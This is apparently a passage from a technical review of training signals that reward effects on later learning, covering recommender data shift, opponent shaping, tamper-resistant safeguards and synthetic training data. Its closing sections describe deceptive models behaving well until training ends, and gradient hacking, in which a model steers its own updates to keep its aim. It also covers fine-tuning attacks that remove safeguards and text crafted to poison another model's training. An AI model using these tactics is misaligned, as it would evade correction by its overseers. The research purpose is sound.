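The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. With a discount factor of zero, Q-learning estimates the average immediate reward of each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate, though in this experiment it acted at random 10 per cent of the time. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection whatever the agent did next, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the agent would defect. In practice the agent tends to repeat itself, so most of its experience of cooperating comes after cooperation and most of its experience of defecting comes after defection.

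In 3 of the first 5 runs, the agent cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It mostly cooperated in 10 of all 30 runs, and the behaviour still appeared in runs of 50,000 steps instead of 3,000. In the cooperative runs, both estimates hovered around −0.07.

These numbers are consistent with each other. An average of −0.07 for cooperating means that about 7 per cent of cooperative moves followed a defection, since those earn −1 and the rest earn 0. The same average for defecting means that 43 per cent of defections followed cooperation, because $0.43\times0.5-0.57\times0.5=-0.07$. Over a long run, the agent must switch from cooperating to defecting about as often as it switches back. If $c$ is the share of cooperative moves, then

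$$0.43\,(1-c)=0.07\,c,$$

so $c$ is 0.86, inside the reported range. Whenever defection starts to look better, the agent defects several times in a row, collects a series of −1/2 rewards and returns to cooperating.

The result depends on an artificial initialisation. The researchers gave the agent one invented memory of defecting after a defection, with a reward of −1/2, and set its previous move to cooperation. Without this kind of initialisation, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often the problem would arise by itself.

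*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) reports a related result with two separate learners. Each player decides whether to put two dollars into a shared pool, which grows by a factor between 1 and 2 before they split it equally, so a player always earns more by keeping the money. When the growth factor was large, pairs of Q-learners still cooperated much of the time, in cycles. They had no memory of past play, so they could not have been punishing each other for defecting. This makes it more plausible that Q-learning can sustain cooperation through correlated experience, although the problem is different with two learners.

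### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a countermeasure called context swapping. It trains $N$ learners in $N$ copies of the environment and moves every learner to another copy after each step, in a fixed rotation. If a learner gives up reward to improve its environment, the next learner to use that copy gets the benefit.

In the dilemma, each agent now plays against the previous occupant's move instead of its own previous move. Defecting still earns an agent half a point more, but another agent loses the full point. PBT compares agents with each other, so an agent that cooperates lowers its own score, raises a rival's and becomes less likely to survive. In Q-learning, the swap breaks the link between an agent's current action and the previous move it plays against.

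Swapping reduced undesired behaviour to nearly the level of plain learners in both unit tests, and every Q-learning run passed. The exceptions were small populations with short intervals. With 10 learners and $T=1$, agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

### The recommender simulation

The news recommender is a less artificial test. At each step, the simulation draws a reader from ten types, the recommender chooses which of ten kinds of article to put at the top, and the reader clicks on an article. Let $W_{x,y}$ be the interest of reader type $x$ in article type $y$, and let $g_x$ be that type's loyalty, which determines how often such readers return. After the recommender shows article type $\hat y$ to a reader of type $x$, the updates are

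$$g_x\leftarrow g_x+0.03\,W_{x,\hat y},\qquad W_{x,\hat y}\leftarrow W_{x,\hat y}+0.003,$$

after which the simulation rescales that reader type's interests to a fixed overall length. Readers who like what they see come back more often, and everyone becomes more interested in what the recommender shows them.

The recommender is a small neural network that learns by gradient descent to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 of them, each with its own readers, and ran 20 trials with PBT and 20 without, using matching random seeds. Every 10 steps, PBT replaced the weights of the least accurate recommenders with those of the most accurate. It did not tune any settings, so it influenced the recommenders only by copying weights.

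PBT made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the audience and its interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, most audiences consisted of a single type of reader. The simulation's rules guarantee some shift with any recommender. A more accurate recommender shows readers their favourite topics more often, so part of the extra shift could come from faster learning.

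The researchers therefore compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those trained with PBT had caused more shift than the others when accuracy was above 60 per cent, but less when it was low. The researchers interpret this to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that PBT reveals. The comparison is imperfect because readers with narrower interests are easier to predict, so high accuracy can result from the shift as well as cause it. The findings also held only when the initial audience was roughly even and loyalty changed faster than interests.

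Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) provide more direct evidence in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They re-ran the simulation with 100 random seeds and changed the score that PBT used for selection. One version scored each recommender as if readers' interests had stayed as they were at the start. Another used the interests that readers would have developed under random recommendations. Neither version gave a recommender credit for changing its readers' interests.

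Interests drifted less under these scores, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. This suggests that PBT had caused part of the drift by giving credit for changed interests. The audience mix shifted about as much as before, as intended, because the researchers considered it acceptable to win loyal readers through good service. Some drift in interests remained, and even random recommendations caused some. Removing the incentive to cause a change doesn't prevent that change from happening as a side effect of ordinary good performance.

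### Why swapping failed for the recommender

Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift when Krueger and colleagues combined it with PBT, and without PBT it mainly slowed learning. In the larger re-run by Farquhar and colleagues, swapping reduced the shift at first but eventually increased it, because exposure to varied readers made the recommenders more accurate, and accurate recommendations narrow readers' interests faster.

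The method aims to keep a learner from visiting the same copy twice before the outer loop acts. In the original simulation, which had 20 copies and an interval of 10, no recommender did so. The difference is how long an action's effects last. In the dilemma, the environment stores only the last move, which the next learner overwrites. In the simulation, readers' interests build up over the whole run, so a recommender that returns after 20 steps finds readers it has already influenced. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that reusing the same environments weakens the incentive without removing it.

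All 20 audiences start out identical, but they develop differently, so a recommendation that suits one may not suit another. Swapping learners between audiences separates them from the effects of their actions, but it also makes their prediction task harder. Swapping doesn't cause this difficulty in the dilemma, which has only two states and the same best immediate action in both.

### Why an exact meta-gradient could miss these incentives

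None of these outer loops backpropagated through training. PBT selected among learners after each training interval, and REINFORCE weighted sampled actions by the rewards that followed. The experiments therefore don't show that exact meta-gradients, such as those REPLAY computes, would reveal the same incentives.

In the prediction test, an exact meta-gradient would not reflect the incentive. The next state depends on the second guess only through the threshold at 0.5. Moving the guess from 0.30 to 0.31 does not change the next state, so the derivative along this path is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. A backward sweep through the whole run would still pull the guess towards zero.

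A smoothed objective would include the effect. Suppose an outer loop adjusts the second guess directly, starting from zero, and averages the loss over random perturbations with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 16 per cent of the perturbed guesses then exceed the threshold. Raising the average guess increases this share at a rate of 0.48 per unit, while the added loss from a worse guess has a slope of zero at the starting point. With $\sigma=1$, the smoothed gradient favours a higher guess. Evolution strategies estimate this kind of gradient, so they could reveal an incentive that exact differentiation misses.

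An outer loop also cannot differentiate through real readers, so its derivative would include their reactions only if the training calculation contained a differentiable model of them. An outer loop that measures outcomes needs no such model, because the readers' reactions already affect the score.

### Later work

No larger replication of the unit tests seems to have appeared in 2025 or since. In *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs*, one of the original researchers proposes giving language models the prisoner's dilemma, but reports no results. The basic difficulty, according to the post, is that the tests evaluate learning algorithms, whereas a pre-trained language model is the product of one. Someone would have to tell the model its goal, and a model that cooperated might only be imitating far-sighted people in its training text. A reply suggests using an invented language to make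 imitation less likely.

More recent research has focused on the inner loop. *MONA* (2025) addresses reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward in ways its designers did not intend. It combines short-horizon optimisation with a far-sighted reward. Approval of an action can reflect its expected later benefits, but the system is not trained on what actually follows. According to the abstract, this can prevent multi-step hacking strategies even when the designers cannot detect them.

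The abstract mentions no outer loop, but the 2020 results give a reason to test such methods together with one. A company that trains several recommenders, keeps the one with the best figures after a month and continues training from it is running a slow form of population-based training (PBT). This doesn't imply that the surviving model has anything like a long-term goal, since even a policy consisting of a single number failed the dilemma. With only a few candidates and monthly selection, this outer loop would be much weaker than those that failed the unit tests, where PBT needed large populations and short intervals to produce cooperation.

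## Weights and outputs trained for their effect on later learning

Population-based training gave Krueger and colleagues' recommenders credit for changing their readers, but only as a side effect. Four lines of research deliberately use a look-ahead signal to select a model's own weights or outputs, rather than an optimiser or a learning rule. The outer loop selects them for how they change later learning as well as for their immediate results. Depending on the line of research, it favours starting weights that learn quickly, actions that steer another agent's learning, weights that resist fine-tuning, or text that changes any model trained on it.

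### Starting weights that learn from the text they read

MAML trains starting weights to reach a low loss after a few gradient steps. Researchers first used it on small problems. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models that keep training while they read.

A standard language model uses full attention, which compares each new token (a word or piece of a word) with every earlier one, so each token takes longer to process as the text grows. Tandon and colleagues limit attention to the latest 8,000 tokens and use the model's weights to store information from earlier text. The model reads 1,000 tokens, takes a gradient step on its errors in predicting them, and reads the next 1,000 with the updated weights.

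Updating a model on the text it reads is an old idea, but earlier versions mostly trained the starting weights as if they would never change. Call the losses on the first two batches of a document $l_1$ and $l_2$. Ordinary training minimises the average of $l_1(w)$ and $l_2(w)$. The look-ahead objective measures the second loss after the update from the first batch:

$$\tfrac12\big[l_1(w)+l_2\big(w-a\nabla l_1(w)\big)\big]\approx\tfrac12\big[l_1(w)+l_2(w)-a\,g_1\cdot g_2\big],$$

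where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of the two losses at $w$. The last term is the alignment term that Nichol and colleagues derived for MAML, here between neighbouring passages of one document. It favours weights at which learning to predict one passage also helps to predict the next.

In a toy experiment to isolate the effect of this training, the researchers removed attention entirely, so the model could remember earlier tokens only by updating its weights. The model predicted almost as well as one with full attention when its starting weights had been trained for these updates, but barely better than a model with no memory when it started from ordinary weights.

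The full method differentiates through the updates using second derivatives. Pre-training uses documents of 8,000 tokens, so the loss on the last batch depends on seven earlier updates. A second stage, with 5 per cent as many tokens as pre-training, extends this to as many as 127 updates for texts of 128,000 tokens.

Keeping such a run stable took several restrictions. Steps based on single tokens could make the gradient explode by chance, so each update uses 1,000 tokens. Updating the attention layers in the inner loop destabilised the outer loop, so the inner loop updates only the MLP layers, which process each token separately, in the last quarter of the network's blocks. Each of these blocks also has a second MLP layer that stays fixed in the inner loop, to protect what the model learned in pre-training. Even so, the second stage was unstable for models with 125 million and 350 million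 parameters on texts longer than 32,000 tokens.

The restrictions also limit the model's memory, which consists of the updated layers. A 24-layer model with 760 million parameters did not benefit fully from longer texts when only one or three layers were updated. Updating six was enough, and updating twelve worked about equally well.

After pre-training, the 760-million-parameter model had a loss of 2.805 with updates and 2.825 without them, while a standard model with full attention had 2.827. The updates account for nearly all the improvement over full attention. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters and trained on 164 billion tokens, had a lower loss than full attention on texts of 128,000 tokens and ran 2.7 times as fast. Most of the reduction in loss came from tokens early in the text, and near the end the two models' losses were almost equal.

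The updated weights did not retain exact details. When the researchers hid a pass key in a text of 128,000 tokens, the 3-billion-parameter design with full attention found it 99 per cent of the time, and the design with updates found it 6 per cent of the time. Its attention window covers 8,000 tokens, which is also about 6 per cent of the text. At shorter lengths, the success rate again roughly matched the share of the text inside the window, so the updates seem to have stored almost none of the keys. This happened because the outer loss averages over all tokens, and remembering one arbitrary string hardly changes it.

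### Agents that shape another agent's learning

When two agents learn at the same time, each one's behaviour becomes part of the other's training data. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method that accounts for this influence by optimising an agent's return after its opponent's next update.

Let $u$ and $v$ be the weights of the agent and its opponent, and let $V_1(u,v)$ and $V_2(u,v)$ be their expected returns. LOLA assumes that the opponent is a naive learner, which treats the agent as fixed and takes the step $\Delta v=\eta\nabla_v V_2(u,v)$. The agent then moves its weights in the direction

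$$\nabla_u V_1+\eta\,\big(\nabla_u\nabla_v V_2\big)\,\nabla_v V_1.$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient. In the second term, the matrix $\nabla_u\nabla_v V_2$ describes how a change in the agent's weights would alter the opponent's next step, and $\nabla_v V_1$ describes how that step would change the agent's return. LOLA uses a linear approximation of the new return, accounts for only the next update, and ignores the effect of $u$ on $\nabla_v V_1$.

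The main test was the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents play the same game repeatedly. Each agent gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3.

A simplified version shows what the extra term does. Player 2 cooperates with probability $q$ in every round. Player 1 cooperates with probability $r$ if player 2 cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects. With a discount factor of 0.96, as in the experiment, their average discounted rewards per round are

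$$V_1=-2+2q-0.96\,rq,\qquad V_2=-2-q+1.92\,rq.$$

Player 1's ordinary gradient for $r$ is $-0.96q$, which always pushes towards less cooperation. But $r$ also affects player 2's learning. The slope of $V_2$ with respect to $q$ is $1.92r-1$, so player 2 learns to cooperate more only if $r$ is above about 0.52. LOLA adds a term for this effect, $1.92\,\eta\,(2-0.96r)$. At $r=0.5$, $q=0.2$ and $\eta=0.1$, the ordinary gradient is −0.19 and the extra term is +0.29, so LOLA raises $r$ and player 2 soon starts learning to cooperate.

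In the full game, each agent could respond differently to each combination of previous moves. Over 50 runs with exact gradients, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. When they had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, they averaged −1.17. Foerster and colleagues also paired the two kinds of learner:

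| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

The naive learner also did better against LOLA than against another naive learner, although it gained less than the LOLA agent did.

LOLA needs the opponent's weights. In a coin-collecting game where picking up coins of one's own colour counts as cooperation, agents that had the weights did so about 80 per cent of the time. Agents that estimated the weights from the opponent's behaviour did so about 60 per cent of the time. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA's assumption of a naive opponent is false when both agents use LOLA, and that the method can move agents away from stable solutions. *LOQA* (2024) describes several corrections, including one that mixes LOLA with a more stable look-ahead rule.

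#### Including the agent's own next update

LOLA differentiates through the opponent's update but not through the agent's own. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, include both in a method called Meta-MAPG. Suppose each agent takes one ordinary step with learning rate $\alpha$, which leads to new weights $u'$ and $v'$. By the chain rule, the derivative of the first agent's new return with respect to its starting weights is

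$$\underbrace{\big(I+\alpha\nabla_u^2V_1\big)\,\nabla_{u'}V_1(u',v')}_{\text{own learning}}+\underbrace{\alpha\,\big(\nabla_u\nabla_vV_2\big)\,\nabla_{v'}V_1(u',v')}_{\text{peer learning}}.$$

The own-learning term is MAML's gradient, with a plus sign because the agent maximises a return. The peer-learning term resembles LOLA's extra term. Kim and colleagues derive a version for sampled games and any number of updates.

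One of their examples shows why the peer-learning term matters. In a game with $V_1=uv$ and $V_2=-uv$, suppose the opponent starts at $v=1$ and $\alpha=1$. After one update, the agent is at $u+1$ and the opponent is at $1-u$, so the agent's return is $1-u^2$, which is highest when the agent starts at $u=0$. At $u=0.5$, the own-learning term of the gradient is +0.5 and the peer-learning term is −1.5. An outer loop that used only the own-learning term would keep raising $u$ until it reached 1, where the return is 0, compared with 1 at $u=0$. Meta-PG, an earlier method, leaves out the peer-learning term, and its performance got worse during training on this game.

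Kim and colleagues used Meta-MAPG to train an agent's starting weights against a population of learning opponents in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, then tested the agent on new opponents. Its total reward over the series of updates was 13.8, compared with 6.1 for Meta-PG. Against opponents unlike those in training, the figures were 11.1 and 7.6. Agents trained by other methods defected immediately, and their opponents soon learned to defect too. The Meta-MAPG agent cooperated at first, then defected while its opponent was still trying to cooperate.

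It behaved similarly in rock-paper-scissors, where it lost slightly in the first two batches of games and won much more in later ones. The peer-learning term made little difference when two agents jointly controlled a simulated robot for a shared reward, because the partner was already learning to raise that reward.

#### Longer horizons without second derivatives

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) treats a series of games, with the opponent's updates between them, as one long episode. An ordinary policy gradient then credits an action in an early game with rewards from later ones, without differentiating through the opponent's updates.

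The opponent usually learns from many parallel games, so one action has little influence on the opponent's update. But that update changes the opponent's behaviour in all the parallel games, so the method credits the action with later rewards from all of them. An earlier method gave too much weight to the current game, and its agents learned to defect.

The learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners by cooperating just enough to keep them cooperating. In the simplified game above, suppose player 1 keeps $r$ at 0.53 and player 2 eventually cooperates in every round. Player 1 then averages −0.51, while player 2 averages −1.98, barely better than it would get from mutual defection.

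Two agents that had learned extortion became cooperative when they trained against each other. Agents that trained in a mixed group of naive and learning-aware opponents also learned to cooperate with other learning-aware agents. But groups made up only of learning-aware agents could not escape mutual defection. These agents never saw an opponent learn from one game to the next, so they got no training signal about how defecting now would affect the opponent later.

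Looking further ahead also stopped LOLA agents from cooperating. LOLA simulates naive updates that start from the opponent's actual weights. After a few updates, the simulated opponent still resembles the real one, another LOLA agent, which does not give in to extortion. After 20 updates, it behaves more like a naive learner, which gives in to extortion. Both agents then tried extortion and got low rewards. The gradients in this test were exact, so the longer look-ahead objective caused the result, not noise.

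Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested the idea on language models. Both players were copies of Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, and each move was a single token. One copy, the shaper, played five games of 20 rounds against the other, which updated its weights after every game. The shaper updated only after all five games, to maximise its total reward. It could therefore benefit from the opponent's first four updates without differentiating through them.

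Two ordinary learners settled on mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game and two other competitive ones, the shaper led its opponent to behaviour that the shaper could exploit. In cooperative games, shaping improved coordination. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of all earlier outcomes, while the opponent's included only the previous round, so memory may account for part of the difference. The main results come from five random seeds and very simple games.

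### Weights that resist fine-tuning

Anyone who downloads an open-weight language model can fine-tune it, and a few steps are often enough to remove its safeguards. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduces TAR, a method that trains weights so that such fine-tuning fails. TAR trains starting weights to be far from what an attacker wants, whereas MAML trains them to be close to good solutions for many tasks.

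TAR begins with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. It then minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb E\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(w))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(w),$$

where $\text{attack}(w)$ is the model after a simulated fine-tuning attack. The tamper-resistance loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the attack has failed, and the expectation averages over different attacks. The retain loss keeps the unattacked model's predictions and internal activations on harmless text close to what they were. Without it, the outer loop could succeed by ruining the model.

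For dangerous knowledge, each simulated attack lasted 64 steps, and the outer loop made 750 updates. TAR treats the total change in the weights over those 64 steps as a constant, so it computes the gradient of $L_{\text{TR}}$ at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones without differentiating through the attack. This is MAML's first-order shortcut, which replaces the product of 64 per-step factors with the identity matrix. The shortcut prevents that product from exploding, but the gradient then leaves out how changing the original weights would change the path of the attack. That path affects training only because the outer loop simulates new attacks from the updated weights.

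The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ determined what kind of resistance the model learned. When the objective was to make the attacker's own loss as high as possible, that loss rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack but soon fell again. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by rewarding high entropy, which means predictions spread evenly over many tokens. With this objective, the simulated attacks eventually failed at all 64 steps.

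They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge, where guessing gives 25 per cent. The attacks in these tests usually lasted 500 steps, about eight times as long as the simulated ones. The table gives average accuracy:

| Subject | No safeguard | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | Best other method after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
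| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

This resistance came with an average drop of 10.6 points in accuracy on general-knowledge questions. TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for the original model. A score for conversational ability also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

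Averages also hide which attacks TAR resists poorly. Tamirisa and colleagues report that its resistance varied between attacks and depended on which ones they had simulated in training. They added some of the test attacks after these had broken earlier versions of the method. This makes the final test harder, but it doesn't show how well TAR would resist attacks nobody had thought of.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), an outside evaluation of recent defences, concludes that safeguards remain vulnerable if they suppress harmful behaviour without removing the knowledge behind it. It recommends testing them against a wider range of attacks and proposes a further training method that makes existing safeguards more resistant. TAR's outer loop can reward resistance only to the attacks it simulates, so good results on similar attacks are weak evidence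 of general durability.

### Text rewarded for its effect on another model

A language model's outputs can become training data for another model. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, reward a text generator for what its text does to a model trained on it. Their method works as follows:

1. The generator, a Llama 3.2 model, paraphrases a batch of Wikipedia articles.
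2. A copy of a second model, the target model, trains on the paraphrases for a fixed number of steps.
3. An exact meta-gradient gives the effect of each paraphrase's weight in the training loss on some measure of the trained copy.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the generator, with these derivatives as rewards.
5. The trained copy is no longer needed, and the next round starts from the original target model.

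The derivative passes through the target model's training but not through the generator, because text consists of discrete tokens. The meta-gradient gives each paraphrase its own reward. The simplest alternative would give the whole dataset a single reward based on the trained copy's score, so each training run would produce only one number.

Thrush and colleagues chose strange targets to see how much control this allows. In one experiment, they tried to draw a QR code in the weights of GPT-2. Each weight in a 21-by-21 patch of the output layer served as a pixel, black or white depending on whether training raised or lowered it. Each round trained GPT-2 for 96 steps on 98,304 paraphrases. After 200 rounds, training on the generator's text produced a QR code that a phone could scan.

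The researchers used a smaller target, the number 67 drawn in 42 pixels, to compare horizons. They computed rewards from 96, 8 or 1 steps of GPT-2's training and kept the total number of paraphrases the same, so the generator got 40 updates with the longest horizon and 3,840 with the shortest. The final test always trained GPT-2 for 96 steps. Only the 96-step rewards produced a perfect image, on a second attempt with different articles after the first had come close.

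Across these experiments, longer horizons gave somewhat better and more stable results, but the relationship was weak. When the goal was to shrink the weights of GPT-2's output layer, one-step rewards helped at first and then brought no further improvement.

Thrush and colleagues prove that, if the target model trains by plain gradient descent, their rewards approximate the true gradient for the generator. Part of the error bound is proportional to $\sqrt{aT}$, where $a$ is the learning rate and $T$ the number of steps, so the guarantee weakens as the horizon grows, which is in some tension with the results above. But the theorem compares the rewards with the best signal for the same $T$. A generator trained on one-step rewards can follow its own objective accurately and still do badly after 96 steps, as with the short-horizon bias in learned optimisers.

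The target model's optimiser mattered more than the horizon. The method worked with Adam but failed with plain gradient descent, even after the researchers tuned the learning rate. For a single step of gradient descent, the reward reduces to an inner product between the gradients of the paraphrase's loss and the target measure. Adam's first step, however, moves most weights by nearly the same distance, regardless of the size of their gradients. Adding a paraphrase therefore changes the update most for weights where the gradients from the rest of the batch almost cancel, and the inner product does not include this effect.

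With Llama 3.2 as the target model, the researchers could differentiate through only one training step, but this was enough to train the generator for two other goals. When they measured the target model's loss on German, Spanish, French or Italian text, the generator learned to write its paraphrases in that language, although the prompts and articles were in English and did not mention translation. The generator also learned to produce a random 32-character identifier when they measured the target model's loss on it, although the identifier had not appeared in any of the generator's initial outputs.

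The paraphrases that encoded the number 67 read like ordinary rewrites of Wikipedia articles. The reward depended on how the text changed GPT-2's weights, so reading the text would not reveal its purpose. Thrush and colleagues warn that attackers could use the method to poison training data. However, the QR code comes from a single run, and the method needs a differentiable target and a lot of computation for each target.

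## What each kind of look-ahead rewards

A present choice, such as the value of a weight, an action or a piece of text, can change a later loss in three ways. It can change the learner's own later weights, the data that the learner meets later, or the weights of other learners. Call the choice $c$, the own weights $w$, the later data $D$ and the other learners' weights $v$. The effect on a later loss $L$ is then

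$$\frac{dL}{dc}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\frac{dw}{dc}}_{\text{own weights}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial L}{\partial D}\frac{dD}{dc}}_{\text{later data}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}\frac{dv}{dc}}_{\text{other learners}}.$$

The paths can combine, because new data also change the weights trained on them. Most look-ahead signals include only some of these terms.

Unrolling over a fixed dataset includes only the path through the model's own weights. The batches are the same whatever the model outputs, so $dD/dc$ is zero, and if nothing else trains on those outputs, $dv/dc$ is zero too. A longer horizon doesn't change this. Krueger and colleagues describe the incentive to shift one's own data as absent in this setting rather than hidden, so no outer loop can reveal it. In metagradient descent, the outer loop changes the training data, but the model's outputs have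 no influence on that change.

Suppose showing a certain article raises a recommender's later loss by 0.01 through the recommender's own updates and lowers it by 0.05 by making readers more predictable. A backward sweep over logged clicks would measure only the first effect, which makes the article look slightly harmful. The article would look helpful in an outer loop that compares recommenders on live readers, because that comparison includes both effects and the net change in loss is −0.04.

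A dataset may also be fixed only within one run. If a developer selects among models over several generations, and each generation trains on web text that includes the previous one's output, a model's output can again affect later training through the data.

The path through other learners is the peer-learning term that Kim and colleagues added to the meta-gradient. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) tested it separately from the own-learning term in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*. In one of their games, Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if both hunt a stag, but both hunting hares is also stable because a lone stag hunter does badly. Ordinary policy gradients led to joint stag hunting from 27.0 per cent of 441 starting points. Adding both look-ahead terms raised this to 42.6 per cent, and the peer-learning term accounted for the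 gain. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, methods with that term reached cooperation in 32 to 37 per cent of runs, compared with 8 per cent for ordinary gradients and for own-learning alone.

This difference arises because the own-learning correction is proportional to the agent's own gradient. At an equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing alone, that gradient is zero, so the correction is too. The peer-learning correction depends on how the other agent's step would change this agent's return, which need not be zero. The results were clear in tiny games but noisier with neural networks.

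### The cases compared

| Case | What the outer signal adjusts | Horizon | How the outer loop estimates the signal | Path of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned optimisers | The optimiser's weights | 100 to 200,000 steps | Mostly evolution strategies | Own later weights |
| Metagradient descent | Data weights, learning rates | The last 150 to 325 steps for data, the whole run for learning rates | Exact backward sweep | Own later weights |
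| Reinforcement learning rules | Discounting, or a whole update rule | 1 to 20 updates | Meta-gradient through a short window | Own later weights, with recorded experience held fixed |
| Population-based training | The model's weights and settings | One interval, with effects carried over between intervals | Comparison of scores | Own later weights and later data |
| MAML, test-time training | Starting weights | 1 to 127 updates | Exact or first-order meta-gradient | Own later weights |
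| Tamper-resistant training | Weights for release | 64 steps of a simulated attack | First-order meta-gradient | Own later weights, as an attacker changes them |
| LOLA, Meta-MAPG | An agent's weights | One or more updates | Exact or sampled gradients | Other learners, plus own later weights in Meta-MAPG |
| Learning-aware policy gradients | An agent's weights | A series of games, with the opponent's updates between them | Ordinary policy gradient | Other learners |
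| Text for training another model | The text generator's weights | 1 to 96 steps of the other model's training | Exact meta-gradient, used as a reward | Another learner |

The outer signal adjusts how a model learns in the first three rows and directly adjusts the weights of a model or agent in the others. Only population-based training both adjusts weights directly and has a path through the learner's own later data.

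### An argument for concern

The worry that look-ahead training might give a model long-term aims of its own depends on four premises:

1. A look-ahead signal favours what pays later.
2. What it favours is the model's own behaviour.
3. The path of the credit includes the world or the training process.
4. The resulting behaviour generalises as a long-term aim.

If all four hold, such a model might accept a worse result today in order to change its users or its own later training.

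A signal can favour later benefits only if it measures them, and many do so badly. Short windows favour learning rates that are too low, and in one of the language models that Lee and colleagues tested, exact derivatives failed to predict the results of retraining over 400 steps. For outer loops that differentiate through long runs, this is a good objection to the premise. It is weaker for outer loops that compare results, because the results include later effects even when training is chaotic. Chance differences between runs do make that comparison noisier.

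The second premise fails for learned optimisers, data weights and reinforcement learning rules, because the credit goes to the training setup. The setup can also shape behaviour, for instance when data weights favour examples that teach a particular habit. But an outer loop that measures loss on a fixed test set favours only habits that lower that loss, and influencing people doesn't lower it.

The second premise does hold when a company repeatedly keeps the best of several trained models. Choosing the best of eight gives at most three bits of information, and doing so monthly for a year gives at most 36. That may be enough to spread a behaviour that some candidates already have, but probably not to build a complicated one from scratch.

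In MAML and in test-time training on fixed documents, the model's outputs don't affect which data comes next, so a fixed dataset removes any incentive to influence users. But credit still passes through the model's own updates, which can leave an incentive to influence those updates. That seems harmless when the outer loss rewards learning well, as in MAML, but tamper-resistant training rewards weights that resist learning.

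The fourth premise has the least support. Kim and colleagues' agents exploited unfamiliar opponents only in the game they had trained on, and the policies in the prisoner's dilemma unit test, each a single number, could not plan.

A common objection is that an outer loop copies whatever scored well in the past, so it may produce a collection of habits that used to lead to later reward, with no calculation of consequences. One reply is that a planner can exploit an opportunity that no earlier model has met, so it should outscore a model with fixed habits when conditions change, and the outer loop would then copy the planner. The counterargument is that planning helps only if the planner's predictions are good enough, because a search over many plans tends to pick those whose value it overestimates. Fixed habits can also be wrong, so neither argument holds in general. An experiment could distinguish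 a planner from a model with fixed habits by changing the delayed rewards after training and telling the model about the change. A planner should adjust at once, whereas a model with fixed habits would need more training.

Natural selection produces both habits and planners. It favours whatever reproduces now, but it acts on lineages over many generations, so it can also favour traits whose benefits come later. The review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment in which Barnett and colleagues (2025) forced populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch back and forth between two ecological states. One lineage evolved a short DNA repeat that mutates very easily, which let it adapt again at each switch. The repeat prepared the lineage for future changes without any planning. Selection over many generations can also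 produce planners whose aims differ from what it selected for. Humans, for example, rarely plan to leave as many descendants as possible. But short-term advantage often wins. In mice, a cluster of genes called the t haplotype spreads by disabling sperm that lack it, even though it makes its carriers less fit. Natural selection resembles population-based training more than meta-gradients, because it keeps variants that did well and never computes a direction of improvement.

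Long-term behaviour can also arise without an outer loop, as it did in the Q-learners that cooperated with their later selves. A language model may imitate far-sighted people in its training text. An aim without a deadline may also be simpler to learn than one with a deadline. And if evaluators reward work that they expect to have good results next year, a model can get more reward today by learning to predict those results.

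Deception is another possible route to far-sightedness. A model with the wrong aim would get more reward in training if it also cared about what happens afterwards, because it would then have a reason to behave well until training ended. But gradient descent changes a model in small steps. If the benefit of deceiving arrives only after a very long training run, making the model slightly more far-sighted brings no extra reward, so gradient descent does not push it in that direction.

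### Gradient hacking

If further training might change a model's aim, the model would have a reason to influence its own updates. Hubinger's *Gradient hacking* introduced the term for a deceptive model acting in ways that cause gradient descent to update it in a particular way. In the post's main example, the model checks whether its aim is intact and fails badly at its task if not. Each derivative in a gradient is computed with the other weights held fixed, so changing the aim alone would raise the loss. Gradient descent would therefore leave the aim as it is, and the model would never have to fail on purpose.

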